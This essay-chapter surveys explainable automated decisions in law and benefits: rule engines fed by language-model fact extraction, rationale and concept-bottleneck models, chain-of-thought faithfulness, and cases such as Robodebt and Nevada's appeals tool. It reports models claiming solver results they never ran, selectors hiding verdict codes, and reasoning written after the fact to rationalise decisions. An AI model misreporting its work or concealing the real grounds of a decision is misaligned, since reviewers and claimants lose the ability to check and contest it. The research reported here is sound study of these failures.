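A program could also request a missing fact before its absence counts against anyone. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Toulouse that does this for police forces that want to process or share personal data. The paper's running example is article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as health records. The police may process such data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards for the person's rights. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has made public.

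The system has two rules for each article. An applicability rule checks whether the article concerns the situation at all, which here means that the processing involves sensitive data. A compliance rule checks the conditions:

necessary AND safeguards AND (authorised OR vital interests OR public)

The word "only" in article 10 also implies that processing sensitive data is otherwise forbidden. The Toulouse team therefore added a default ban and an exception rule that lifts it when the article's conditions are met. The system then combines the results of all the rules and shows the user the conclusion with the provisions that support it. If it finds both a permission and a prohibition, it reports the contradiction, prompts the user to choose which rule should prevail and sends the answer to an expert for validation.

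When an article applies but the situation satisfies no compliance rule, the system identifies facts to request from the officer. It turns each applicable rule into a tree of yes-or-no conditions and follows the tree until a condition fails. A simple version stops there and requests information about that condition, so an officer who had left out both the necessity and the legal authority would have to answer two rounds of questions. This version also starts with the rule whose tree it got furthest through, which means a rule with three gaps near the end can come before a rule with one gap near the start.

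The improved version removes the failed condition and any that depend on it, then tests the rest of the rule again. It repeats this until all the remaining conditions pass, then generates questions about all the gaps at once. The same method would give a refused applicant every ground for refusal in a single letter.

The way these parts fit together seems flawed. The system asks questions only if no compliance rule is satisfied, but the default ban is itself a compliance rule, and sensitive data alone satisfy it. An officer who forgot to enter the necessity would apparently get the answer "prohibited" without being asked anything. The team has so far run only proof-of-concept tests and plans larger ones with real data.

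### A language model for the facts, a rule engine for the decision

These systems need facts in a fixed form, but people describe their circumstances in letters. Suppose Maria writes that her daughter pays the heating bill and that she pays her daughter back every month. A language model can read the letter and decide whether to enter `pays_heating(maria)`. A rule engine such as s(CASP) or Prolog then decides the claim.

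The model's reading of the letter remains unexplained. The proof tree would show that Maria pays for her own heating, but not why the model thought so. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) argues that an auditor who inspects the logic program is guaranteed to see the path by which the system reached its decision. This is true only of the path from the extracted facts to the decision.

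Researchers tested GPT-5 on 100 invented cases from SARA, a set of questions about nine sections of US tax law. Each answer had to match the tax owed to the nearest dollar.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 writes both the rules and the facts as code | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 writes the facts, using similar solved cases; people have coded the rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |

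In the last row, the rules are correct and Prolog applies them exactly, so the nine wrong answers must come from GPT-5's translation of the cases. The proof trees for those wrong answers would look as orderly as the other 86.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested more models on the same collection. GPT-5.2 got 72.9% of tax amounts right on its own and 87.5% when it extracted facts for hand-coded rules. After the researchers changed numbers in both the statutes and the cases, it got 62% right on its own and 85% with the rules, which suggests that it had partly memorised the originals. On yes-or-no questions, the model did better on its own, with 89.7% right compared with 85.7% with the rules.

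Hand-coded rules add less accuracy as models improve. On the original tax amounts, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83%. Newer models have since replaced both, so accuracy may soon be a poor reason to use a rule engine. A reviewer would still want one because it applies the same rules every time and can show which ones it applied.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that a model's behaviour can change without notice. They tested rules with nested exceptions, like the heating grant's but deeper. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 spacecraft certification cases wrong. They reran each of those seven cases ten times, and it failed every time. By April most of the errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. A reviewer who reran a March refusal in April might therefore have got a different answer.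 Simpson and colleagues work for a company that makes a competing rule engine, whose perfect score is weak evidence because it measures agreement with their own coded rules.

One precaution is to extract the facts twice and decline to answer if the two sets differ, as the system described in *CPUNeSy* (2026) does. In the paper's example, two people agree to sign a service contract within thirty days and one then refuses. Both extractions produced the same four facts, which lead to a right to damages in three rule steps. But a model can misread a text the same way twice. The researchers reconstructed the published derivation after the fact from stored facts and outputs, though anyone can check it against the rules.

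The reviewer also needs proof that the rule engine ran. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and then report a logic solver's results. All five sometimes reported results without running the solver, and these could contradict its actual output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it reported results itself, and 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver on its translations. Its own reports were therefore more accurate but less faithful. An office should keep the engine's own log and not rely on the model's account of the result.

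Wang and colleagues found that ordinary legal reading relies on unwritten assumptions. They relabelled 400 examples under strict logic, and in 89 of them the original annotators' conclusion no longer followed from the text. A model that translates a letter has to add such assumptions or leave gaps, and a reviewer should be able to see which it did.

### Words that need judgment

Statutes also use words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "good cause", which require someone to weigh the circumstances. Designers deal with these words in several ways.

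The most common approach is to leave the judgment to a person and record the answer as a fact. In the Toulouse system, "strictly necessary" is a value that the official using it sets to true. The explanation then lists the processing as necessary without showing why, which is where a dispute would probably begin. The official should have to record the reason for that choice so that the reviewer can examine it.

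Another approach is to work out the consequences of each possible judgment. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) presents s(LAW) as an extension of s(CASP). According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), s(LAW) returns several answers if a term is ambiguous or an official has discretion. If the heating statute allowed a grant for "good cause", the program could report that Maria is entitled if she has good cause and not entitled if she does not. The official would then know that the remaining question is whether she has good cause. If the answer were the same either way, the official would not need to decide that question.

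Designers can also replace a vague word with a number, for example by treating 30 days as a "reasonable" time to reply. This is easy to trace, but it creates a rule that the legislature did not make. Courts in Britain and Australia generally do not allow officials with discretion to apply a fixed policy without considering the individual case. It is usually better to encode the definite conditions of such provisions and leave the rest to an official.

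### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a calculation can be simple, exact and unlawful. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and claimed back any benefit above the amount due on that average income.

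Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$13,000, and averaging gives

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500

dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights when they earned nothing. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would claim A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. The person owed nothing.

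Anyone could repeat this calculation, and a proof tree would have described it accurately. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an accurate explanation of the calculation would not have justified its result. Linking each step to a legal provision would have helped, because no provision allowed the department to treat an average as proof of fortnightly earnings. A programmer could still have attached a section number to the averaging step, though, so a reviewer has to read the provision as well as the citation.

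The scheme also counted missing evidence against people, as happened with the empty field in Maria's file. Many had to find payslips that were several years old, and if they could not, the scheme used the average as their income.

In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that averaged income could not establish her debt. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

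At least one reviewer had found the error much earlier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite the ruling. The software kept applying the same rule to everyone else for more than two years.

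## Models that pick out evidence or concepts before deciding

Much of a benefit or asylum file consists of letters and reports. A neural network can read the whole file and decide the case, though nobody can follow how it reached the decision. Two designs keep the network but restrict what its final step can use. One gives that step only selected passages from the file, and the other gives it only the answers to named questions, such as whether the claimant can climb stairs.

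### Selecting passages, then deciding

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a pair of models on beer reviews whose writers had also scored each beer. The first model, the selector, gives every word in the review a probability of being kept and draws a selection from those probabilities. The second, the decider, predicts the score from the kept words alone. Nobody marks the important words in advance. Training looks for the lowest average value of

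cost = (predicted score − true score)² + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches

where a switch is any point at which the selection starts or stops. The two λs are prices. If λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02, one phrase of ten words costs 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, while ten scattered words cost 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. The scattered words are worth keeping only if they reduce the squared error by 0.36 more than the phrase does, which is a lot when scores run from 0 to 1.

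When the models predicted the score for a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the text, and 96% of the words it kept came from sentences people had marked as about appearance. For words chosen by attention weights, the figure was 81%.

Training the two models together is difficult. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls it a "chicken and egg" dilemma, because the selector needs a good decider to learn from and the decider needs good selections. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this by training the models one after the other. They train a first model on full texts and use it only to score the importance of each word. They then keep the highest-scoring part of each text and train a new decider that never sees anything else. These are their best results, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

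| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Selected text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| What is this news story about? | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| What did this medical trial find? | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Is this answer about a passage true? | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is small for long texts such as film reviews, which tend to repeat themselves, and larger for single sentences.

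### What the guarantee covers

With either way of training, the words left out cannot affect the decider, however complicated it is. If a benefit model passes on only three sentences from a doctor's letter, a reviewer can be certain that the decider did not use the claimant's nationality from page one.

But the selector read page one, and it might have picked the three least favourable sentences in the letter because of the claimant's nationality. The guarantee would still hold. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why it selected a particular passage or how the decider used it.

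Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a dominant selector. They give the example of a review that describes an interesting film about the history of Iran and says the writer was disappointed only that it was so short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The decider would then also classify it as negative, and the explanation would look sensible. Someone disputing the decision could object that the model ignored "interesting", but would have no reason to suspect that "Iran" had affected the decision.

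### Selections that encode the verdict

The selected words need not be relevant. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that first classifies the whole text as positive or negative. It then passes on the first word if the text is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the decider only has to count the words. A less obvious version passes on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the classification. Readers would find that explanation convincing, although it reveals no more than the first version does about how the model classified the text.

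Penalising each extra feature during training can encourage a selector to encode the verdict in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that selecting a single feature is enough to do this when the input fully determines the outcome and there are at least as many features as possible outcomes. For example, a selector could pick the postcode for every refusal and the date of birth for every award, whatever their values.

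Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of such codes in trained models. They gave a separate model only the positions of the selected words and had it guess the verdict. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for Jain and colleagues'. The positions therefore carried some information about the verdict, though the deciders may not have used it. The lower figure for Jain and colleagues' design suggests that separate training leaves less room for a code, although their selections still come from a model that has learned to predict the verdict from the full text.

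Zheng and colleagues also tested how stable selections are by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same. The selection changed in about 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to sentences and got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

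A reviewer can check whether a selected passage supports the decision, even without knowing why the model selected it. Some researchers therefore go a little too far when they conclude that accepting an unexplained selection is no different from accepting an unexplained decision. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge film reviews from the selected passages alone. People were right 92% of the time, so the passages were not just a code that only the model could read. However, they were also right 84% of the time from random passages of the same length.

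### Attempts at repair

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the whole explanation for one positive beer review is a full stop. The selector had picked full stops from positive reviews but not from negative ones, so the decider learned to treat a full stop as a sign of praise, although nothing in the original reviews linked full stops to praise.

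The repair adds a third model, an attacker, which searches negative reviews for words that the decider will treat as positive, and positive reviews for words it will treat as negative. If the selector has come to use full stops as a code for the verdict, the attacker finds them. Training then pushes the decider towards a 50–50 verdict on whatever the attacker found. Afterwards the attacker succeeded only about half the time, close to chance. The match between selected words and passages marked by people rose by as much as nine points, from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. However, the repair targets meaningless patterns, so it would probably not catch a selector that chose a relevant sentence for a discriminatory reason.

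*Learn from A Rationalist* trains a small selector on a larger model's selections. This makes training easier, but a reviewer would then have to ask why the larger model made those selections.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reverses the order, using a single model that reads the full text, decides, and marks the passages that support its decision. Training rewards the model when the marked passages alone produce the same decision and the remaining text does not. The passages can no longer determine the decision, and accuracy should not suffer. But because the model decides from the whole text, there is no longer a guarantee that its decision rests on the marked passages. Training makes faithful passages more likely but does not ensure them, although Brinner and Zarrieß say it does, so someone still has to test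 them.

### Passages from human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested whether extracted passages make sense to a lawyer. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They built a new collection because, in one earlier set, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" belonged in that category. The classifier scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

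In the study, the classifier read each case in full and made its prediction, and both extraction methods then searched for passages that would account for it. MaRC, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes as explaining predictions "post hoc", looks for passages that preserve the prediction when kept and undermine it when removed. ISR scores words in seven ways and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

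The main test used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. A second expert then saw only the passages chosen by the first expert, by MaRC and by ISR in turn, for a total of 30 sets. For each set, this expert judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines over twelve pilot cases.

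ISR's passages failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. The first expert marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, but less text in total than MaRC.

One person made all 30 judgments, although the paper's title refers to experts, and the judgments covered only ten cases. However, an earlier round supports the same conclusion. Several experts judged individual passages from five other cases, and by majority vote found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and eight of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

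It is unclear whether the methods missed what drove the predictions or the classifier relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer. MaRC did much better than random selection on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures of faithfulness that a later section explains. This suggests that the classifier did rely on such fragments, but the evidence is weak because MaRC searches for passages that do well on closely related measures. If the classifier did rely on them, a select-then-decide model trained on the same cases might select them too, and its explanations would be useless to a court even though they accurately showed what the decider had used.

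Expert judgments are expensive, so the researchers also had three language models assess the same 30 sets. They measured each model's agreement with the second expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 had the highest score, 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), on whether the passages were sufficient. No model scored above 0.29 on whether the passages supported a violation, and Gemma 2 scored −0.23, which is worse than chance. Showing the models examples of the expert's own judgments did not reliably help. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

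### Deciding from named concepts

Even a well-chosen passage does not show what information the model used from it. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system that partly addresses this by linking each extracted sentence to a named item of evidence. One version decides from these sentences alone, while another also reads the full report, so the sentences are no longer guaranteed to be the only basis for its decision.

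A concept bottleneck model bases its decision only on concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the model estimates a value for each of ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part uses only those ten values to calculate a grade from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can correct that value and the model will recalculate the grade.

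Koh and colleagues simulated correcting a model's concepts, using readings that radiologists had already recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. An official reconsidering a disability claim could likewise change "can walk 50 metres" from yes to no and see whether the refusal still stands. The result would be a true counterfactual statement about the model, but it would not show why the model predicted that the claimant could walk that far.

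Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the correct concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's estimates. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the model minimises

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network, on the x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species:

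| Training | Typical x-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Joint training did best on the birds, but it lets the first part change what its concept scores mean. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the x-rays, replacing the scores with the correct values made the grades slightly worse. Independent training gave the best grades once all ten concepts were corrected.

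### Hidden information in concept scores

The bottleneck guarantees that the second part used only the concept scores, but a score can contain information that its label doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a disability model gives men who can walk 50 metres a score of 0.91 and women who can do so 0.92. A reviewer would read both as "yes", but the second part could use the last digit to treat men and women differently.

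*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it classify someone as male. Such leakage is easy to miss because it does not make the decisions less accurate, and it can occur even when the concept scores are accurate. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

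The simplest fix is to round every score to yes or no before the second part receives it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that this reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. A wrong answer on a concept that hardly matters can still act as a signal. Independent training should also help, because the second part never receives the first part's scores during training and so cannot learn a code from them. On the birds, an independently trained model would have misidentified about four more in every hundred than a jointly trained one.

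Some designs deliberately give the second part extra information from the input, usually because the listed concepts do not cover everything relevant. Then even the basic guarantee fails. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this extra information can substantially reduce accuracy. That may justify keeping it in a bird guide, but in a benefit decision it would allow the outcome to rest on grounds that nobody can name or contest. Adding the missing concepts to the list would be better, although people would then have to label them in the training cases.

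There are several ways to test for these problems. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so they carry no information about the outcome. A model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) instead feeds in wrong concept values. If the model's decisions barely get worse, it is bypassing its concepts.

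A reviewer should ask for more than one test, because a model can do well on one even if its concepts don't explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the outcome than the true concepts do. A score of 0 means no leakage. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a variant called ProbCBM scored 0.108. A design called ECBM had the best score, 0.002, but it was the only model whose concepts did not explain its decisions, because it predicts the outcome from the image instead.

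## Decisions and reasons written by language models

A language model can read a whole benefit file and write both the verdict and a page of reasons, without the restricted final step of the designs just described. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the file and everything the model has written so far. Therefore, only text written before the verdict can affect it.

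### Verdict first, reasons after

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims disability benefit, and the office asks a model for a verdict followed by reasons. Once the model has written "refused", the reasons cannot change the verdict, but they are influenced by it because the model is continuing a text that begins with a refusal.

This matters most in close cases. Software often draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives "refused" 55% and "granted" 45%, it would grant the claim in almost half of repeated runs, and each time it would write reasons for the verdict it had drawn. The worker would get a confident refusal with no hint that the case was close.

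Reasons that a model writes after its verdict may still be accurate, since the model may cite the same parts of the file that led to the verdict. They can also influence an official who reads them before signing. A reviewer can't tell from the order of the finished letter whether the verdict came before the reasons, because many models write long working first and then a polished answer that opens with the verdict.

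### Chain of thought before the verdict

The reasoning a language model writes out before its verdict is called a chain of thought, and it can make the verdict more accurate. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models with and without it. On logic problems, the chain of thought raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. On questions about acceptable social behaviour, it made almost no difference.

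Reasons written before a verdict do not necessarily cause it. The model still has the file when it reaches the verdict, and its internal calculations may have settled the answer before it wrote anything. Cox and colleagues tested for this early settling by reading the numbers inside each model just before it began its written reasoning. A simple formula applied to those numbers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. On the logic problems, where written reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

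They then replaced the working with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the answer changed in at most a fifth of cases, so the models could mostly reach the same answer without the working. But when they inserted working that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on one of the tasks. A chain of thought can therefore override an answer that the model could have reached without it.

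Finally, the researchers pushed the models' internal numbers towards the wrong answer while the models wrote. One model then stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

These experiments don't quite prove that the models' answers were fixed before they wrote their reasons. The answer to an easy question is predictable even if the model works it out as it writes, and the pushing continued throughout the writing. The pushing also rarely changed the answers of a model trained to reason at length.

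*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared two ways of predicting the final answer at each point in the working: from the model's internal numbers, and by having another model read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the answer could be predicted from the internal numbers long before it could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved almost together for DeepSeek-R1, though less closely for GPT-OSS. Backtracking in the text occurred almost exclusively in answers where the internal prediction also shifted a lot, so it wasn't just for show.

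Routine benefit claims are probably more like the easy questions than the hard ones. If so, the chain of thought is least informative for the refusals an office issues most often. A later section covers how often researchers have found such reasoning to be unfaithful.

### How training separates the reasons from the verdict

When developers train a model by rewarding only correct answers, the reward does not encourage faithful reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, such training often made the reasoning less faithful.

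Rewarding a model for written reasoning that people like can make that reasoning a less accurate account of its decisions. Suppose a model relies partly on claimants' postcodes. If reasoning that mentions the postcode gets a low mark and reasoning about the doctor's note gets a high one, the model learns to write about the note but may still use the postcode. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model, which scores outputs during training, cannot distinguish real reasoning from rationalisation if it is given only the text.

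Rewards for brevity have a similar effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each word of written reasoning deducts 0.001 points, a 200-word comparison of two medical reports lowers the score by 0.2 points. A model that can make the comparison internally scores higher by leaving it out, even if the comparison decides the case. How much reasoning a model leaves out in practice depends on the size of the penalty and on what the model can do without writing.

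Training can also reward faithfulness, but this has proved difficult. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for faithfulness and correctness conflicted, and that progress on correctness stalled when training combined them. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding the model for depending on its reasoning produced no measurable improvement. The model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

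### When the reviewer gets only a summary

Some providers do not show users the full chain of thought. For example, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the chain of thought and showed a summary written by a model.

A summary of a model's chain of thought is written after the text it describes, so it could not have influenced the verdict. It may also omit the sentence a reviewer most needs, such as a remark about the claimant's nationality. The reviewer has to trust that the summary matches the chain of thought, and that the chain of thought matches what determined the verdict. An office that never received the full text cannot hand it to a court, so it would have to negotiate access in its contract or use a model it runs itself. Without the full text, the reviewer can still check the stated grounds against the file, and test the model by running it again on an altered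 file.

### A form for each legal element

An office can also make the model fill in a form before any outcome exists. American disability law suits this well because it already proceeds in steps. A regulation quoted by Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, first asks whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work, and refuses the claim if so. It then asks whether they have a severe impairment that meets a duration requirement, which is normally twelve months, and refuses the claim if not. Further steps follow, but the process stops as soon as one of them decides the claim. The warehouse worker's form might look like this:

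| Element | Rule | Finding | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial paid work | § 404.1520(a)(4)(i) | No | Employer's letter: last shift on 3 March | None found |
| Severe impairment lasting twelve months | § 404.1520(a)(4)(ii) | No | Doctor's note, 10 March: recovery in eight weeks | Scan, 2 June: disc damage |

The outcome is a refusal at the second step. A reviewer can see immediately that the scan is newer than the note, but a fluent page of reasons might have hidden this.

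If the model writes the outcome itself, the findings can influence the outcome but may have no effect. Ordinary software, such as a rule engine, can instead work out the outcome from the findings, which then fully determine it. But even then, the model may have leaned towards refusal as soon as it read the file, like the selectors in the previous section, and preferred the March note for that reason.

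Asking about each element in a separate request reduces this risk. The office can show the model only the relevant documents, without the claimant's name or the earlier findings, so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The model may still infer which answer leads to a refusal. It may also miss connections between documents, such as a contradiction between a payslip and the medical history.

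### A second model that writes the reasons

Pasquale and Malgieri discuss a system in which one program scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. A chatbot trained on past opinions then writes reasons for the result. Its text could not have influenced the score, and it has no special information about what did. Pasquale and Malgieri call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs" and argue that claimants cannot properly contest a decision if the reasons they are given did not produce it.

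They also argue that language models only predict the next word and do not understand the cases they write about. This argument gets weaker as models improve, but the objection about grounds does not, because even an excellent lawyer given only the file and the score would have to guess why the score was low.

A model can also draft reasons for a decision that an official has made but not yet issued. Writing reasons can change an official's mind, but Pasquale and Malgieri argue that this becomes less likely as drafting tools get better at supporting a judge's first view. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has suggested accepting machine-written opinions if expert judges cannot distinguish them from human ones, but passing that test would show only that the opinions are plausible.

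Pasquale and Malgieri would let software approve the clearest claims without written reasons, but not refuse any. They cite a year in which about 1.04 million people applied for disability benefits. Of these, 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people waited longer than they should have. Since few people contest an award, this seems a sensible use of a score that nobody can explain. Auditors would still need to check which deserving claimants the software leaves waiting.

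### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment department began working with Google in September 2023 on a tool that drafts decisions in unemployment appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). An official called a referee hears the appeal by video. The tool then reads the transcript and the documents, compares them with the law and earlier cases, and recommends a decision. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the referee will sign the draft or, if they disagree with it, revise it, and that the department will investigate any discrepancy.

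Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), credits the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was still testing it on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks. In tests, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents, but the department's director said these problems had been fixed. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as rolled out and criticizes the lack of an opt-out for claimants.

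Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, but human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the tool, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool could slow down the simplest appeals. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only if the review was very cursory.

The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. This tests outcomes, and a correct outcome can come with wrong reasons. The reasons matter in Nevada because a court cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warns that a court may therefore be unable to overturn a decision based on a fact the tool invented.

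### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

In an essay for AUSPUBLAW, Pasquale argues that checking the facts in a draft is not enough, because the official has a duty to think about the case. The main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. The statute required a minister to consider representations about whether the land was sacred to First Nations women, but he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that staff could help him find the facts and arguments but could not weigh them for him, and Justice Kiefel wrote of the representations that "A mere summary of them cannot suffice for this purpose".

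On this view, it makes no difference whether a clerk or a language model wrote the summary, or how good it was. Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant a fishing licence, and accepts that a minister need not read every page of a very long file.

The duty in *Tickner* came from a particular statute, and Pasquale acknowledges that American courts focus on whether an agency has explained its decision. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a signed draft looks the same whether the referee spent half an hour on it or thirty seconds, though time records can help. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court set aside two visa cancellations after finding that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on more than 700 pages.

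The argument's strength depends on why the official's thinking matters. If it matters because it leads to better decisions, the argument weakens once drafts become more accurate than referees. If it matters because claimants are owed the attention of a person who can appreciate their situation, more accurate drafts do not weaken the argument, because they do not provide that attention. Pasquale relies on both reasons, but only the second would justify a permanent ban on delegation.

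A milder proposal is for judges to disclose their use of AI. In its guidelines for courts, UNESCO asks judges to identify the parts of a ruling that generative AI produced. One proposal for European courts would also have them name the system and version, and state when they used it, how they checked its output and whether it changed their first view of the case. The EU's AI Act is unlikely to force such disclosure. It requires labels on generated text about matters of public interest, but exempts text that someone has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

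Identifying the generated passages would take little effort and would show a reviewer which text to check. The same proposal would have judges explain how the system works, which few could do, and the extra writing would take back some of the time the tool had saved. A judge's statement that the tool did not change their mind is also weak evidence, because people are poor at reporting how they reasoned.

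### The case for generated explanations

Caputo replies that officials can also write their reasons after deciding a case, in order to discourage appeals. This is a good argument against treating a human signature as proof that the stated reasons are the real ones, but it does not make a chatbot's guess about a score more accurate.

Caputo's better argument is that generated explanations could help people who cannot afford a lawyer to appeal. A model given the case record, the criteria and the findings behind a refusal could explain them in plain language, give the appeal deadline and suggest what further evidence would help. Indiana's workforce agency expects AI, with human checks, to help it rewrite 750 unemployment documents in two years instead of 13 (*DWD Enhances UI Communication with AI Powered Plain Language Tool*). Those documents do not give reasons for individual decisions, but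 the same method could turn a completed form into a readable letter.

Caputo's position is closer to Pasquale and Malgieri's than it seems. Caputo wants a model to restate grounds that the agency already has on record, and accepts that an explanation must reflect the actual reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri object to using a model to supply missing grounds. An official can compare the model's letter with the recorded grounds and remove anything the model has added, but can't do this if the record contains only a score.

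### Choices for a designer

Asking the model for its verdict before its reasons takes little time or computing, and is good enough for clear awards that nobody will contest. If the office uses this order for refusals, it should label the reasons as written after the verdict.

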